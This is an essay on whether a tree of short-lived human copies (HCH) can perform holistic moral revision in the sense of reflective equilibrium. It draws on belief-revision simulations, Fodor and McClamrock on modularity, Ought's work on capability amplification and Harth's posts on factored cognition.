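They ran both processes on pools of 12, 14, 16 and 18 sentences, the largest of which had nine sentences and their negations. For each size, they generated 50 random sets of arguments and 20 random sets of initial commitments, and they tried 36 combinations of weights. In half of the simulations they replaced 1 − x² with the simpler 1 − x, because they saw no particular reason for the square. This gave 576,000 set-ups in total.

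| Variant | End points that are global optima | Global optima reached | End points that are full RE states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-global, quadratic | 76% | 49% | 9% |
| Semi-global, linear | 73% | 33% | 24% |
| Local, quadratic | 33% | 27% | 5% |
| Local, linear | 45% | 14% | 20% |

The first column is the most relevant to Hugh. If he can revise only one sentence at a time, he usually stops at a position worse than the best he could have reached. This column counts each distinct end point once, even if several runs lead to it. Counting every run separately raises the figure for the local linear variant to 54% and hardly changes the others.

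The second column matters less, because a set-up has about five global optima on average and Hugh needs only one. The figures in the third column are low mostly because few global optima are full RE states (12% in the quadratic model and 27% in the linear one), not because the steps are small. The weights often make it worthwhile to leave some commitments unexplained.

A near miss also counts as a complete failure in these percentages. When Hugh stops at 0.928 instead of 0.956, he counts as missing the optimum, although his position is coherent and arguably better than the optimum. So the results show that small steps often miss the optimum, not that they usually lead to bad positions.

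The local variants did worse as the pools grew, while the semi-global variants reached optima about equally often in all four pools. Four pool sizes are too few to tell how far the decline continues, but it concerned Freivogel and Cacean because local variants are supposed to take over when there are too many sentences for the others. They suggested letting the person change several sentences per step, which might help. With 25 sentences, changing up to two at a time gives 1,251 options, and changing up to three gives 19,651, which is still manageable for a computer.

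Arguments with several premises may also make small steps less effective. If two principles imply something only in combination, a person who adds just one makes the theory longer without gaining that consequence, and may never add the second. Two-premise arguments also produce conflicts like the one about pigs and dogs.

The simulations offer some support for this. When account and systematicity each had a weight of 0.1 in the quadratic model, the semi-global variant led by 16 percentage points if nearly all arguments had one premise and by 60 points if nearly all had two. Freivogel and Cacean thought the number of premises mattered much less in the linear variants, though with the same weights the lead there rose from 3 to 42 points. They advised caution because each point on their graphs was based on only a few sets of arguments. The lines zigzagged so much that other properties of the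 arguments probably mattered too.

Depending on the weights, 9% to 92% of the local quadratic variant's end points were global optima. Small steps tended to work best when account had little weight. When account had less weight than systematicity, the local linear variant did better than all the others, at least when every run was counted separately.

This is less encouraging for the tree than it sounds. Account is the only measure that connects the commitments to the theory. Without it, Hugh could keep his initial commitments and separately pick the most systematic theory. Beisbart and colleagues proved that, without account, every fixed point is a global optimum. Small steps therefore do best where principles and judgments are only loosely connected, but reflective equilibrium is meant to make them fit each other.

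### What a tree could search

In the local process, the person changes one sentence at a time but chooses each change by calculating Z for the whole state, including every commitment and everything that follows from the theory. A copy in HCH with a small context cannot do this alone, so the local process is not a model of such a copy. If the copy sees only three of Hugh's commitments, it may make a change that improves those three but makes the whole state worse, which never happens in the local process. In this respect, Freivogel and Cacean's figures are too favourable to a single copy.

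But a copy can ask other copies for help, and much of the work of calculating Z can be divided as easily as the inspections in Cotra's search for a house. Penalty points for account and faithfulness are assigned sentence by sentence. Once the copies know what follows from a theory, each can check whether the theory implies a given sentence, whether Hugh accepts it now, and whether he accepted it at the start. A copy above them then adds up the points.

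Choosing the best commitments for a given theory is also easy. Where Hugh had no initial view, he should follow the theory, and where the theory implies what he already believed, he should keep the belief. If the theory contradicts or fails to imply an initial commitment, he can keep it and take a penalty point on account, or give it up and take one on faithfulness. Z then depends only on how many of these commitments he gives up, so with 25 sentences he has at most 26 values of Z to compare, although there are 3²⁵ possible sets of commitments.

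Finding the right theory is harder, because principles can jointly imply things that none of them implies alone. Whether a principle is worth adding depends on which others are already there, so the copies cannot judge principles one by one. In 1998, Paul Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt proved that finding the most coherent set of beliefs is NP-hard in a related model, where pairs of beliefs support or exclude each other. Computer scientists widely believe that NP-hard problems have no fast general solution.

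HCH can still solve a small enough problem of this kind by brute force. Tanja Rechnitzer's reconstruction of a paper on trolley cases by Judith Jarvis Thomson has 25 sentences, not counting negations, which makes about 850 billion candidate theories. One person checking a theory every second would need around 27,000 years. Each of the 1.1 billion copies in cousin_it's tree would get about 760 theories. Each copy could discard the inconsistent theories, find the best commitments for each of the rest, and report the best combination. Copies higher up would compare these combinations until one was left. It would be a global optimum, which neither the semi-global nor the local process guarantees.

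This advantage soon disappears as the pool grows. Each sentence added triples the number of candidates, while each level added to cousin_it's tree multiplies the copies by ten, so one more level offsets about two more sentences. With 40 sentences, each copy in the original tree would have to check about eleven billion theories, and Hugh's views on ethics surely take more than 40 sentences to write down.

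A more basic difficulty is that somebody has to define Z before the search can begin. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes reflective equilibrium from mathematical optimization because optimization needs a formally specified objective, whereas reflective equilibrium involves working out how principles and judgments should change. In the model of Beisbart and colleagues, the sentences, arguments and weights are given at the start and never change.

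In the rationing example, people changed their minds after noticing that everybody ages but nobody changes race. If this sentence is missing from the pool, a billion copies can go through every possible theory without coming across it. They will find the best position for someone who never thought of it. Copies could look for missing sentences before the search begins, but Z doesn't help with that part of the work.

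The value of the brute-force search also depends on whether justification comes from reaching a good state or from following the right steps. Beisbart and colleagues lean towards the first view, at least for their model. On that view, a tree that finds the optimum by trying everything has done better than a patient thinker who stopped at 0.928.

### Small revisions without a score

More recent models use less information per step. In their introduction to a collection of papers on reflective equilibrium, Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) describe a model by Bert Baumgaertner and Charles Lassiter in which several people revise their views and share their verdicts. Each person has a rule for classifying examples and a first intuition about each example. When the two conflict, the person can check how others classified that example. The more people were in contact with each other, the more likely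 they were to end up with the same rule.

Copies of Hugh could share verdicts in the same way if their messages listed earlier decisions. One copy would then be less likely to approve of eating pigs while another relies on it being wrong. But the simulation measured agreement, and copies who follow precedents can agree on a mistake the first one made.

Richard Lohse's model, from the same collection, is closer to Freivogel and Cacean's local process. Lohse simulated citizens with different moral doctrines who revise their views piecemeal, to find out when they come to share a conception of justice. They came to share one more often when more of the doctrines implied it. Because the citizens start from different commitments and do not influence each other, the result is weak evidence about copies who start out the same and divide one person's revision among them.

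The best evidence that small revisions can improve a whole set of beliefs without any overall score comes from language models. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, simulated groups of authors who wrote about the order of 200 items, such as which of two tennis players is taller. Each author was consistent, but the authors disagreed. Betz and Richardson then trained 120 small language models, each on one group's texts.

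The models' beliefs largely followed the share of authors who held each view, and they inherited the problem that List and Pettit found in the court of three judges. A model might rate it likely that player 1 is taller than player 2, 2 is taller than 3, and 3 is taller than 1. In some models, Betz and Richardson found such a conflict in one in five of the triples they checked.

They then had each model generate short texts, starting from sentences to which it gave a high probability, and trained it on the results. They repeated this 600 times. The texts often followed valid patterns of inference, so they sometimes reached sentences to which the model had given a low probability, and training on these sentences raised that probability. In one set of groups, conflicts fell from roughly 15% of triples to less than 4%. Further training on the original texts brought no comparable improvement.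 The models were not told to be consistent, and no measure of their consistency guided the training.

This is a point in favour of HCH, because each text dealt with only a few sentences, much as a copy would. But the artificial language contained only comparisons between two items, so the same few kinds of inference exposed all the conflicts. Betz and Richardson did not know whether the method would work in a natural language. Moral conflicts are also harder to recognise than the contradiction in saying that each tennis player in a circle is taller than the next.

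Each correction also changed the network that generated the model's next text, so 600 rounds of small changes could add up, and one round could affect beliefs that that round's texts didn't mention. Copies of Hugh share no such network, so a correction reaches the next copy only if a message contains it.

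## Whether many narrow views can do the work of one wide view

If a correction reaches a copy only when somebody has put it into a message, one may suspect that the tree cannot do holistic revision at all. Spelled out as an argument, the suspicion is this:

1. How good a revision is depends on the whole set of Hugh's beliefs.
2. Each copy sees only part of that set.
3. So no copy can tell whether a revision is good.
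4. So the tree cannot tell either.

The first inference, that a copy cannot judge because its view is partial, assumes that judging something that depends on the whole requires looking at the whole. The second, that the tree cannot judge because no copy can, assumes that a tree can do nothing its copies cannot do singly. The second assumption is false as a general rule about systems and their parts, since Hugh can assess a moral principle and none of his neurons can. But neurons adjust their connections as Hugh learns, and copies have nothing comparable, so Hugh's brain does not show that a tree of copies could assess a moral principle.

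### Beliefs as a web

Philosophers usually credit W. V. Quine, who pictured a person's beliefs as a web, with the claim that the whole set matters. McClamrock (1989), in *Holism Without Tears*, summarizes the picture as "anything can conceivably bear on anything else" and gives an example. Someone learns that a friend bought brand X coffee. Everybody knows that the good guys are boycotting brand X, so this person concludes that the friend is not one of them and that it would be unwise to vote Republican at the friend's urging.

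Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of psychology, turned this into a claim about the mind in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He called belief formation isotropic, because evidence for a belief can come from anything else the person knows, as the evidence about the friend came from the coffee. He also called it Quinean, because how well a belief is supported depends on features of the whole belief system, such as how simple the system is when it includes that belief. Both words fit moral reflection. People who changed their minds about rationing care by age did so partly because everybody ages, a fact from outside ethics. A moral principle also gains support by explaining more of the rest of a person's outlook.

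Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, contrasted thinking with seeing. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has measured them. Fodor concluded that vision is encapsulated, meaning it draws on what reaches the eye and a limited store of its own information, but cannot access much of what the person knows. He believed that higher thought is not encapsulated and combines information from subjects that seem largely unrelated.

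A copy of Hugh is encapsulated in that it can use all the beliefs Hugh started with, but it knows what other copies have since found or changed only if a message includes it. The longer a revision has been going on, the more of these findings and changes a copy is missing.

### Local steps with global effects

McClamrock granted for the sake of argument that beliefs form a web, but denied that anything follows about whether the mind works through local processes. His main example comes from perception. Most people see nothing much in a certain blotchy picture until somebody tells them that it is a dalmatian sniffing the ground. Then they see the dog and can even say which paw is farthest forward. Similarly, listeners who cannot tell whether Mick Jagger is singing "he prayed" or "depraved" hear the right words after looking them up. So what people know affects what they perceive.

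This does not require the visual system to have access to everything a person knows. Psychologists had found that people recognise the word "doctor" faster if they have just seen "nurse", an effect called priming. McClamrock suggested that people can prime themselves. The visual system receives a picture of a dog from the rest of the mind and matches it against the blotches. Its only direct inputs are that picture and whatever is on the retina, but any of the person's beliefs can affect which picture it receives. Someone walking down a path at night with good reason to think it is full of dangerous animals, for example, will be primed to see lurking shapes. McClamrock did not know whether perception works like this, but his argument only required that it could.

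A copy of Hugh could be in the same position as the visual system. It works only with its message and its memory, but the contents of the message can depend on anything the tree has found out. So a narrow view does no harm if it contains the right things. However, somebody has to choose them, and McClamrock describes this choice as holistic, just like forming a belief. In his example the rest of the mind chooses, but in HCH the choice is made by another copy, whose view is also narrow.

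Speech shows how hard the choice can be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) describes an experiment with sentences in which the first sound of a word is missing. Listeners fill in "*eel" as "wheel" in "the *eel is on the axle" and as "peel" in "the *eel is on the orange". A copy that received only the damaged word could not repair it however long it thought. Whoever divided up the sentence would have to know that the last word mattered.

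The tree can address isotropy by looking everywhere, which a single person cannot do. The route from coffee to the vote has a few short steps, and a copy can take each one with two or three beliefs in view. If every belief suggests ten others worth following up, there are 10,000 chains of four steps. A large tree can follow them all, so no one has to guess in advance where the important one starts. It will still miss a connection if no copy recognises it on seeing the two beliefs side by side, and every extra step multiplies the number of chains by ten.

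Following chains will not settle the Quinean part, because whether Hugh's outlook as a whole has become simpler is not a link between one belief and another. Copies can work it out from local pieces if somebody has told them what to count, as they can with much of the score Z from the formal model. McClamrock makes the general point using the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes and how it does so. A cash register may add by summing the digits in the last column, carrying one if necessary and moving left, and no single step takes account of the whole sum. In the same way, what a person believes might ideally depend on everything they know, even if every process that produces the belief is local.

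One can also resist the holism argument by denying that real people take the wide view. The psychologist John Morton, commenting on Fodor's book in *Too little and too latent* (1985), wrote that he could not attribute to his own belief system the integrity Fodor saw in his own. McClamrock cites an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a city where 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness to a hit-and-run accident, who gets the colour right 80% of the time, says the cab was blue. Most people conclude that it probably was, overlooking the proportion of blue cabs they have just read. The cab was more likely green, because the chance that it was green and the witness mistook it for blue is 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17, while the chance that it was blue and the witness saw it correctly is 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12. Scientists also keep their subjects apart. Clark Glymour, in a reply to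 Fodor that McClamrock quotes, remarked that astrophysicists never cite botanical facts, except out of whimsy.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers later went further than Fodor, holding that the whole mind is modular, including the systems for reasoning and decision making. They use "modular" in a looser sense than he did. If they are right, a patient Hugh is already a collection of specialised processes, and the tree has a lower standard to meet.

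Real people also overlook relevant information, which would help the tree in a comparison with them. But reflective equilibrium is an ideal, and people who ignore the number of green cabs fall short of it. McClamrock thought that forming beliefs may be holistic as an ideal and "grossly local" in practice. He said the ideal might roughly describe what people would believe if they had unlimited working space and plenty of time for information to spread, but that real people are not that smart. HCH is an attempt to provide this space and time, so a lack of them can't excuse its local reasoning.

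How much has to spread between copies depends on how Hugh's beliefs are linked. The economist Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the links within its parts are stronger than the links between them, as is usually true of a company's departments. Suppose Hugh has 200 moral beliefs in ten groups of twenty, and one copy can consider a whole group at once. Of the 19,900 pairs of beliefs, only 1,900 lie within a group. If most of the other 18,000 pairs are unrelated, messages can carry the few links that remain. McClamrock could not think of any case in which his political views had affected his judgment about a Celtics game. Moral beliefs are probably harder to separate, since a view about what makes a life worth living bears on abortion, euthanasia, farming and much else.

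### What copies can compute by handing on notes

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* reviews methods, mostly from Christiano, for combining many workers who have fifteen minutes each. In its first example, a worker who needs to multiply 351 by 5019 can ask others for 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019, then add up the replies to get 1,761,669.

A relay lets work continue for longer than any one worker has. Each worker receives the problem, the number of shifts left and the previous worker's notes. A copy in HCH can get the same effect by asking a copy below it to continue from its notes, then returning the answer. Each shift uses up a level of the tree. cousin_it's tree has 1.1 billion copies but only ten levels, so a relay in it lasts at most ten days. To match someone who works on a problem for forty years at 250 days a year, a tree needs 10,000 levels, although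 10,000 copies are enough if each asks only one question. When every step of a revision depends on the one before, adding levels may help far more than adding copies.

With enough levels, a relay can carry out any computation. The standard mathematical model of a computer, the Turing machine, has a tape of symbols and a head that reads one symbol at a time. For each combination of symbol and internal state, a fixed table specifies what to write in that square, which way to move and which state to enter. One copy can perform one step. Its message contains the table, the state, the current symbol and pointers to the tape on the left and right. The copy looks up the right entry in the table, opens a pointer to find the next symbol and passes on an updated message. No copy sees more than a square or two, but the relay can still establish facts about the whole tape, such as whether it contains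 more ones than zeros. Ought therefore describes mechanisms that combine pointers with either relays or sub-questions as computationally universal.

Without pointers, copies have to fit everything into their messages, and a long tape will not fit. In *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger shows how the copies can ask about the tape instead of passing it on. A copy that has to report the machine's state after step 1,000 asks three questions about step 999: what the state and the symbol under the head were, what was just to the left, and what was just to the right. The copies below ask about step 998, and so on down to step 0, where the answer is part of the set-up. The questions fit into messages because even a late step has a short number (a billion has only ten digits). The tree can therefore solve the problems in the class EXP, which a computer can solve in a time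 that grows exponentially with some power of the length of the question. With pointers, it can solve every yes-or-no problem that any computer program is guaranteed to solve eventually.

Hubinger's scheme repeats a great deal of work if copies cannot reuse one another's answers. Each question leads to as many as three more, so finding the state after 23 steps can take 1.3 billion copies, even though they answer at most 576 different questions. Vaniver's worry about proving the same lemma thousands of times applies here. Ought suggests caching, which means saving each answer and looking it up when the question is asked again.

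These results show that the tree can do things that no single copy can. If a computer could revise Hugh's beliefs well by following some program, the tree could follow the same program. The results assume that nobody makes a mistake, but a person who errs once in a million steps will make about a thousand errors in a billion. A bigger gap is that the proofs do not supply the program. Hugh can write down how to multiply, but nobody has written down how to tell when keeping a principle means giving up too much else.

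### Dropping a principle

Hugh might hope to do without a complete program by letting copies use their own judgment and giving them better ways to work together. Ought lists several such methods, and tracing one revision through them shows how much each helps.

Suppose Hugh believes that the only thing that matters in how people treat animals is how much the animals suffer. Twenty of his other judgments rest on this principle, including that painless slaughter does an animal no wrong, that pigs deserve more care than chickens, and that monkeys and mice deserve equal protection if they suffer equally. Then he hears about a man who had his healthy young dog painlessly put down because he was going on holiday. Hugh cannot accept this, so he drops the principle. Now he has to review the twenty judgments. He would hold some anyway, but others have lost their only support. If he loses too many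 that he is sure of, he may prefer to restore the principle and accept what it implies about the dog. He can keep or drop each of the twenty judgments, so there are 1,048,576 possible outcomes.

With notes alone, one copy lists the twenty judgments, and each copy in the relay decides the next one and writes down why. The revision can then take twenty shifts or two hundred, as long as a copy can read the notes and still have time to work. But each copy starts out convinced that only suffering matters, and learns from the notes that Hugh has dropped that principle. If the notes describe the case of the dog, the copy will probably change its mind too. Ought also considers letting workers overwrite old notes, which keeps the notes short but hides the history from later workers. A copy that found an apparently obvious principle missing from the list, with no explanation, might well put it back.

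With sub-questions, twenty copies can review the judgments at the same time, each spending a full shift on one judgment. One copy keeps the judgment about pigs and chickens, now on the ground that pigs are more intelligent. Another keeps the judgment about monkeys and mice, on the ground that intelligence gives an animal no special claim. The two verdicts are still compatible, as they were when both rested on the principle, but the reasons contradict each other. A top copy that reads only the verdicts will not notice the contradiction.

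Pointers help with the judgments that nobody thought to list. The top copy can pass on a file of everything Hugh has written about animals without reading it, and other copies can check whether each entry depended on the principle. Ought notes that without pointers, workers could not even sort a list of a million items, because nobody could receive the list. But the contents of a file don't affect a copy that does not open it. Hugh might come across an old remark while looking for something else and realise that he had been wrong about more than dogs. A copy that chooses what to open by its label is less likely to make such a discovery, and a copy that opens a great deal will not have time to think about what it reads.

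In strong HCH, Christiano's later version, copies can use pointers and have conversations instead of answering only once. A copy that starts a conversation gets a pointer to the other copy as it was before the first message, and after every reply it gets a pointer to that copy's current state. The top copy can therefore ask the reviewer of pigs and chickens why it reached its verdict, tell it the other reviewer's reason, and see whether it changes its mind. The top copy can also return to the reviewer's earlier state and, with one more message, find out what the reviewer would have said if it had heard a different example first, which nobody can do with an ordinary person. If the verdict depends on the order of the examples, Hugh should trust it less.

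Going back also creates more reviewers. If two copies resume from the same state, one reviewer will have heard about intelligence and the other about companionship, and neither will know that the other exists. Somebody has to combine their conclusions. The limit on working time also has to apply to the whole conversation, because a copy that could keep talking and remembering for years would be the patient Hugh. Real workers have no saved states, so Ought would give the record of the conversation to another worker, who would not know any thoughts the previous worker hadn't written down.

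Persistent workspaces come closer to what Hugh needs. A workspace is the document a copy works in. It holds the question, any sub-questions and their answers, and eventually the reply. Normally the work ends with the reply, which was the trouble with the clones who approved noisy houses on the first day. Ought proposes keeping every workspace open so that another copy can improve it later. If that copy changes the reply, the system marks the workspace that used the old reply as stale, and someone has to look at it again. If a copy rewords a sub-question, the system also marks the workspace for that sub-question as stale.

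Suppose the copies that made Hugh's twenty judgments all consulted one shared workspace about the principle. When the workspace's reply changes from yes to no, all twenty judgments become stale. Twenty copies review them, and any changes spread to whatever depends on those judgments, without anyone having to remember that the twenty were connected.

However, the system can follow only the connections that copies have recorded. A copy judging painless slaughter probably relied on the principle that suffering is all that matters without asking anyone about it, because every copy already believes it. Its workspace would then have no link to the principle and would not become stale if the principle were revised. The more basic a belief is to Hugh's outlook, the less likely a copy is to ask about it, so revisions to his most basic beliefs, which ought to spread furthest, may hardly spread at all.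 Hugh could tell his copies to list every assumption they make, but people are bad at listing what they take for granted.

Sharing workspaces also turns the tree into a network, where two judgments can end up supporting each other. Suppose one copy keeps the judgment that killing a chicken painlessly doesn't wrong it, because a chicken loses nothing by dying. Another copy keeps the judgment that a chicken loses nothing by dying, because otherwise painless killing would wrong it, and painless killing doesn't. Both judgments used to rest on the principle and now rest only on each other. Each review looks reasonable by itself, and neither workspace is stale.

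No copy sees enough workspaces to choose which one to work on next, so an algorithm has to choose. Ought thought going through all of them repeatedly might be enough if the aim is only to get good answers eventually. But the order could determine which position Hugh ends up with, as it can for a committee that derives some of its judgments from earlier ones. Improving one workspace at a time is also a form of revision by small steps, which often stopped short of the best position in the simulations.

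More reviews also mean more errors. If each review is 99% reliable, there is an 82% chance that the first twenty are all right, but only a 37% chance that a hundred are. In a persistent workspace, a later copy can correct an earlier one's mistake or spoil something that was right. Ought hoped that persistence would increase reliability on balance but left open how to make this precise.

The copies that gave contradictory reasons about intelligence could not have seen their mistake from their own workspaces, and neither could the copies that let two judgments about chickens support each other. Ought anticipated failures like these and proposed a command that turns the whole tree of workspaces into data for other copies to inspect. Some copies could trace what each judgment rests on and report any chain that leads back to its start, as the one between the judgments about chickens does. Others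 could collect the reasons for all twenty verdicts and look for contradictions. A copy could also inspect the workspaces above its own and learn that its small question about chickens will help decide whether Hugh gives up a principle.

The record of a large tree is too large for one copy to read, so copies have to inspect it in pieces. Ought saw a possible bootstrapping problem in this. Copies could repair the faults of divided thinking if they could reason well about something that large, but they may not be able to reason that well until someone has repaired those faults.

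The problem is milder for some faults. Finding a circle in a diagram of links takes no moral insight, so copies who could never have carried out the revision can still check it for circles. Faults that nobody has thought of are harder to find. If all twenty judgments survive, each with a new reason, the reasons may be consistent and free of circles, but Hugh has replaced one principle with twenty, and his moral outlook has lost most of its unity. Copies could discover this by counting, if someone thought to ask for a count. Many of the features that Fodor called Quinean may also be easy to miss until somebody defines them, even if they are easy to compute after that.

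### Following a procedure and using judgment

Ought also describes meta-execution, another of Christiano's ideas, which divides the work still more finely. Ordinarily a copy reads its workspace and decides what to do next, but in meta-execution another tree of copies makes that decision. These copies get the workspace as pointers, such as one to "the word that starts with letter #4", and open only what they need. Each small step can then get as much thought as a whole tree can give. Meta-execution also protects copies from text that would confuse or mislead someone who read all of it at once. But a copy helping to settle Hugh's view of painless slaughter might see only a few letters of one word.

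A critic can still revive the holism argument. Christiano wanted HCH to capture Hugh's enlightened judgment. If the copies merely carry out the steps of a procedure, anyone who can follow instructions could replace them, and the verdict reflects the procedure rather than Hugh's judgment. But if the verdict depends on what the copies themselves think about animals, each copy's narrow view is a problem again.

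To find out which is true of some part of the tree, one can imagine replacing the copies there with copies of a careful, honest stranger who thinks that animals do not matter at all. The stranger's copies could run the Turing machine without changing its output, but if they reviewed Hugh's twenty judgments, most of the verdicts would probably change.

McClamrock's defence of local processing helps explain the difficulty. It uses the philosopher Robert Cummins's distinction between what an operation is in itself and its role in a larger system. Loading a number from a computer's memory may fetch the next digit of a calculation at one point in a program and the next letter of a text at another. The rest of the mind may treat an image as "my dog Fido" while the visual system treats it only as a certain shape. On this account, parts of the mind can work locally because they pass each other data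 without passing on the role the data had elsewhere. This is harmless in vision. But a copy can rank item 3 above item 8 by their scores without knowing that the items are moral theories, and then its sense of right and wrong cannot affect the ranking.

The verdict might still be Hugh's in some sense. With a complete enough description of his brain, the tree could in principle simulate Hugh thinking for forty years, with each copy computing one tiny step. The copies would only do arithmetic, but the tree would reach the same conclusion as the patient Hugh, for the same reasons. So a verdict isn't necessarily foreign to Hugh just because the copies producing it do not understand it. Whether it is foreign depends on where the procedure came from and what it does.

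This suggests the best reply to the critic, which is that Hugh's own judgment can choose the procedure and check it. People who use a spreadsheet keep their authority over their accounts, as long as they know what the spreadsheet does and have good reason to trust it. And a procedure can be short even if it takes a billion steps to carry out, so one copy may be able to consider all of it. For the principle about suffering, Hugh might write:

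- Find every judgment that rests on the principle, including those whose authors did not mention it.
- For each one, ask whether I would hold it on other grounds, and record the grounds.
- Check the grounds against one another for contradictions and circles.
- Put together the few most promising overall positions, including one that keeps the principle, and let me choose.

Hugh can understand every line of this, argue with it, and test it on a problem small enough for him to judge without help, such as the three answers about pigs and dogs.

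Small trials are weaker evidence than they look, though, because a narrow view does no harm when one copy can see the whole problem. For example, a procedure that checks beliefs only in pairs would pass every trial with two beliefs but could fail a trial with three. Hugh can add trials with known faults hidden in a large set of beliefs, as auditors sometimes do, but he can only hide the kinds of faults he has thought of.

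Hugh also cannot approve a procedure once and never reconsider it, because Goodman's circle applies to procedures too. If the procedure leads to the conclusion that the man was right to have his dog put down, Hugh has to weigh this result against his conviction about the dog, and he may decide that the procedure is at fault. So he needs to see results as well as rules. If he tried to avoid this by writing everything that makes a revision good into the instructions beforehand, he would already need the wisdom he wanted from reflection.

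Hugh's four instructions leave a good deal to his copies' judgment. A stranger could trace links and look for circles without affecting the outcome, but would affect it a great deal by deciding which grounds are convincing or which overall position is best. A sensible tree would combine procedure and judgment, whereas the critic's dilemma treats it as all one or all the other. The copies' narrow view need not matter where they follow good instructions, but where they use judgment, they have to see enough to judge well.

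Some copies need to see more than others. A few pages may be enough for a copy considering whether a chicken loses anything by dying. Choosing between overall positions requires the widest view, and the copy at the top, which makes that choice, has only a summary of each position and a few days at most. The patient Hugh would choose after working through the twenty judgments himself. The holism argument therefore does not prove that the tree cannot revise beliefs well, but a weaker version of it applies to the top copy, which can choose as Hugh would only if the summaries contain what would have persuaded him.

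## What is lost when understanding has to be written down

People often understand more than they can put into words, so even a careful author may write a summary that leaves out what would have persuaded Hugh. *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition* (Harth, 2020) introduces a series of posts on whether divided thinking can solve hard problems. The last post compares a copy that works for an hour at the top of a tree with one person who thinks for a hundred years.

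The tree and the patient thinker both break problems into parts, as someone choosing a Christmas present for a friend does by asking what she enjoys or what she has complained about lately. Harth therefore attributed the tree's disadvantage to two other problems. The alternating problem is that a copy has only an hour to switch between asking questions and using the answers, while the patient thinker can switch millions of times. The translation problem is that a copy has to turn what it learns into text before another copy can use it, and the reader has to turn that text back into understanding.

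### Why a copy cannot ask everything at once

The alternating problem would be harmless if a copy could list all its questions at the start. People usually can't, because each answer changes what they want to ask next. In one of Harth's examples, a chess player studies several lines of play and realises that in most of them the opponent's bishop can trap her queen. She asks how to deal with the bishop only after she has noticed this.

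To estimate this loss, Harth gave every question a difficulty and assumed that a thinker solves it once their progress reaches that number. The estimate then depends on how much progress one answered sub-question brings. Harth thought it absurd to suppose that each answer covers a tenth of the difficulty, since ten answers would then solve anything, and compared three mathematical problems. One is to write 1/(a + bi), where i is the square root of −1, as an ordinary complex number. Someone who asks how to make the denominator real is nearly done, since multiplying top and bottom by a − bi gives (a − bi)/(a² + b²). In a harder exercise about nilpotent operators, asking what "nilpotent" means is only a small step. The third problem is whether every even number above two is the sum of two primes, and asking about the gaps between primes brings almost no progress on it.

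Harth found it more plausible that each answer adds a fraction c of the progress already made, because people who understand a problem better ask better questions. If progress starts at 1, then after t questions it is

f(t) = (1 + c)^t.

With c = 0.1, a copy that asks 50 questions ends with progress of 1.1^50, or about 117. The patient thinker has to work out the answers alone and can give each question only a few seconds, so each one helps much less. If each question helps a thousandth as much, c is 0.0001, and a million questions bring progress to about 10^43. The patient thinker overtakes the copy after about 47,700 questions, which at ten seconds each take about 132 hours, or a little over three weeks of full-time work.

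The 10^43 figure isn't a literal estimate, because progress in the model has no upper limit and no definite unit. The model also assumes that useful questions never run out, that the thinker forgets nothing and that wrong turns do no harm. Harth called the model an approximation, since progress on real problems comes in jumps. The value of c is also a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If better answers raised a copy's c from 0.1 to 0.5, its 50 questions would multiply progress by about 640 million instead of 117.

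A more robust result is that there is a limit to how difficult a problem the tree can solve. Suppose every copy asks 50 questions at c = 0.1. If a copy gets perfect answers from below, it can solve any problem with a difficulty of up to 117 and pass a perfect answer up. But the top copy fails on a problem with a difficulty of 200, because it runs out of time before it understands the problem well enough. Adding levels below does not help, since the answers it gets are already perfect.

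### Handing over half-finished work

The top copy could still write down how far it has got and ask a fresh copy to continue. Harth did not apply his formula to a relay of this kind, but it is easy to extend. Suppose each copy asks k questions and its notes preserve a fraction r of its progress. From one copy to the next, progress then changes by a factor of r(1 + c)^k, so the relay moves forward only if

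r(1 + c)^k > 1.

With c = 0.1, the notes have to preserve more than 62% of the progress if each copy gets five questions, but a little under 1% is enough if each gets 50.

Near the threshold, small differences in how much the notes preserve have a large effect. If each copy asks five questions and the notes preserve half of its progress, the second copy gets 0.8 from the notes, which is less than the 1 it would start with without them. It might as well ignore the notes, and no copy in this relay gets past 1.6. If the notes preserve 70%, the fiftieth copy reaches about 570.

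These figures leave out the time it takes to read. Suppose a copy has time for 50 questions but spends nine tenths of its life reading the notes. It can then ask only five questions, so the notes have to preserve 62% instead of 1%. Shorter notes would leave more time for questions but would probably preserve less.

People argued about this trade-off in the comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, doubted that many short-lived thinkers add up to a powerful one. Christiano asked a commenter whether 100,000 scientists who think for a week each, one after another, could really not match one scientist who thinks for a year. The commenter thought they probably could, because each might need only a day or two to absorb what the others had found, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten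 minutes each could match one scientist with a week, even though they would have about 190 years in total. Someone else could imagine the scientists failing even with a week each, if every one of them spent the whole week digesting the earlier notes.

How long the notes take to absorb depends on the subject. A mathematician can hand over a proof without describing the failed attempts, since the proof is valid without them. If a copy of Hugh has changed its mind about a moral question, it can state the new verdict in one line, but its successor starts with Hugh's old view and has to be persuaded, which may mean going through most of the examples that persuaded the first copy. If those examples took the first copy a whole day, and the successor also has a day, the successor will get no further than the first copy did.

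### Skills that copies cannot pass on

Notes may also preserve little because the writer doesn't know how they reached a conclusion. *Intuition*, an earlier post in Harth's series, argues that this is true of nearly all thinking. Someone who reads "8 × 5" thinks of 40 without noticing a calculation, and someone who catches a ball doesn't know how they worked out where it would land. The post calls these steps cognitive primitives because a person can use them but can't observe how they work. It also quotes Shah on the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who explained one of his answers by saying he had asked himself what form it should take, decided on a continued fraction, and then found the right one.

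People mostly acquire new primitives by working through many examples, which can take years. Copies may pick up a few simple primitives in an hour or a day. But *Intuition* concludes that a tree cannot add much to the set it starts with, although it can start with someone who is already an expert.

Christiano's guess about getting from no calculus to general relativity implies that a tree can do without much of what is lost when understanding is written down. cousin_it, who doubted it, asked Christiano to explain his reasoning, perhaps by describing a typical day at each level of the tree, but got no reply. It would also help to know whether the copies have textbooks, since learning relativity is much easier than discovering it.

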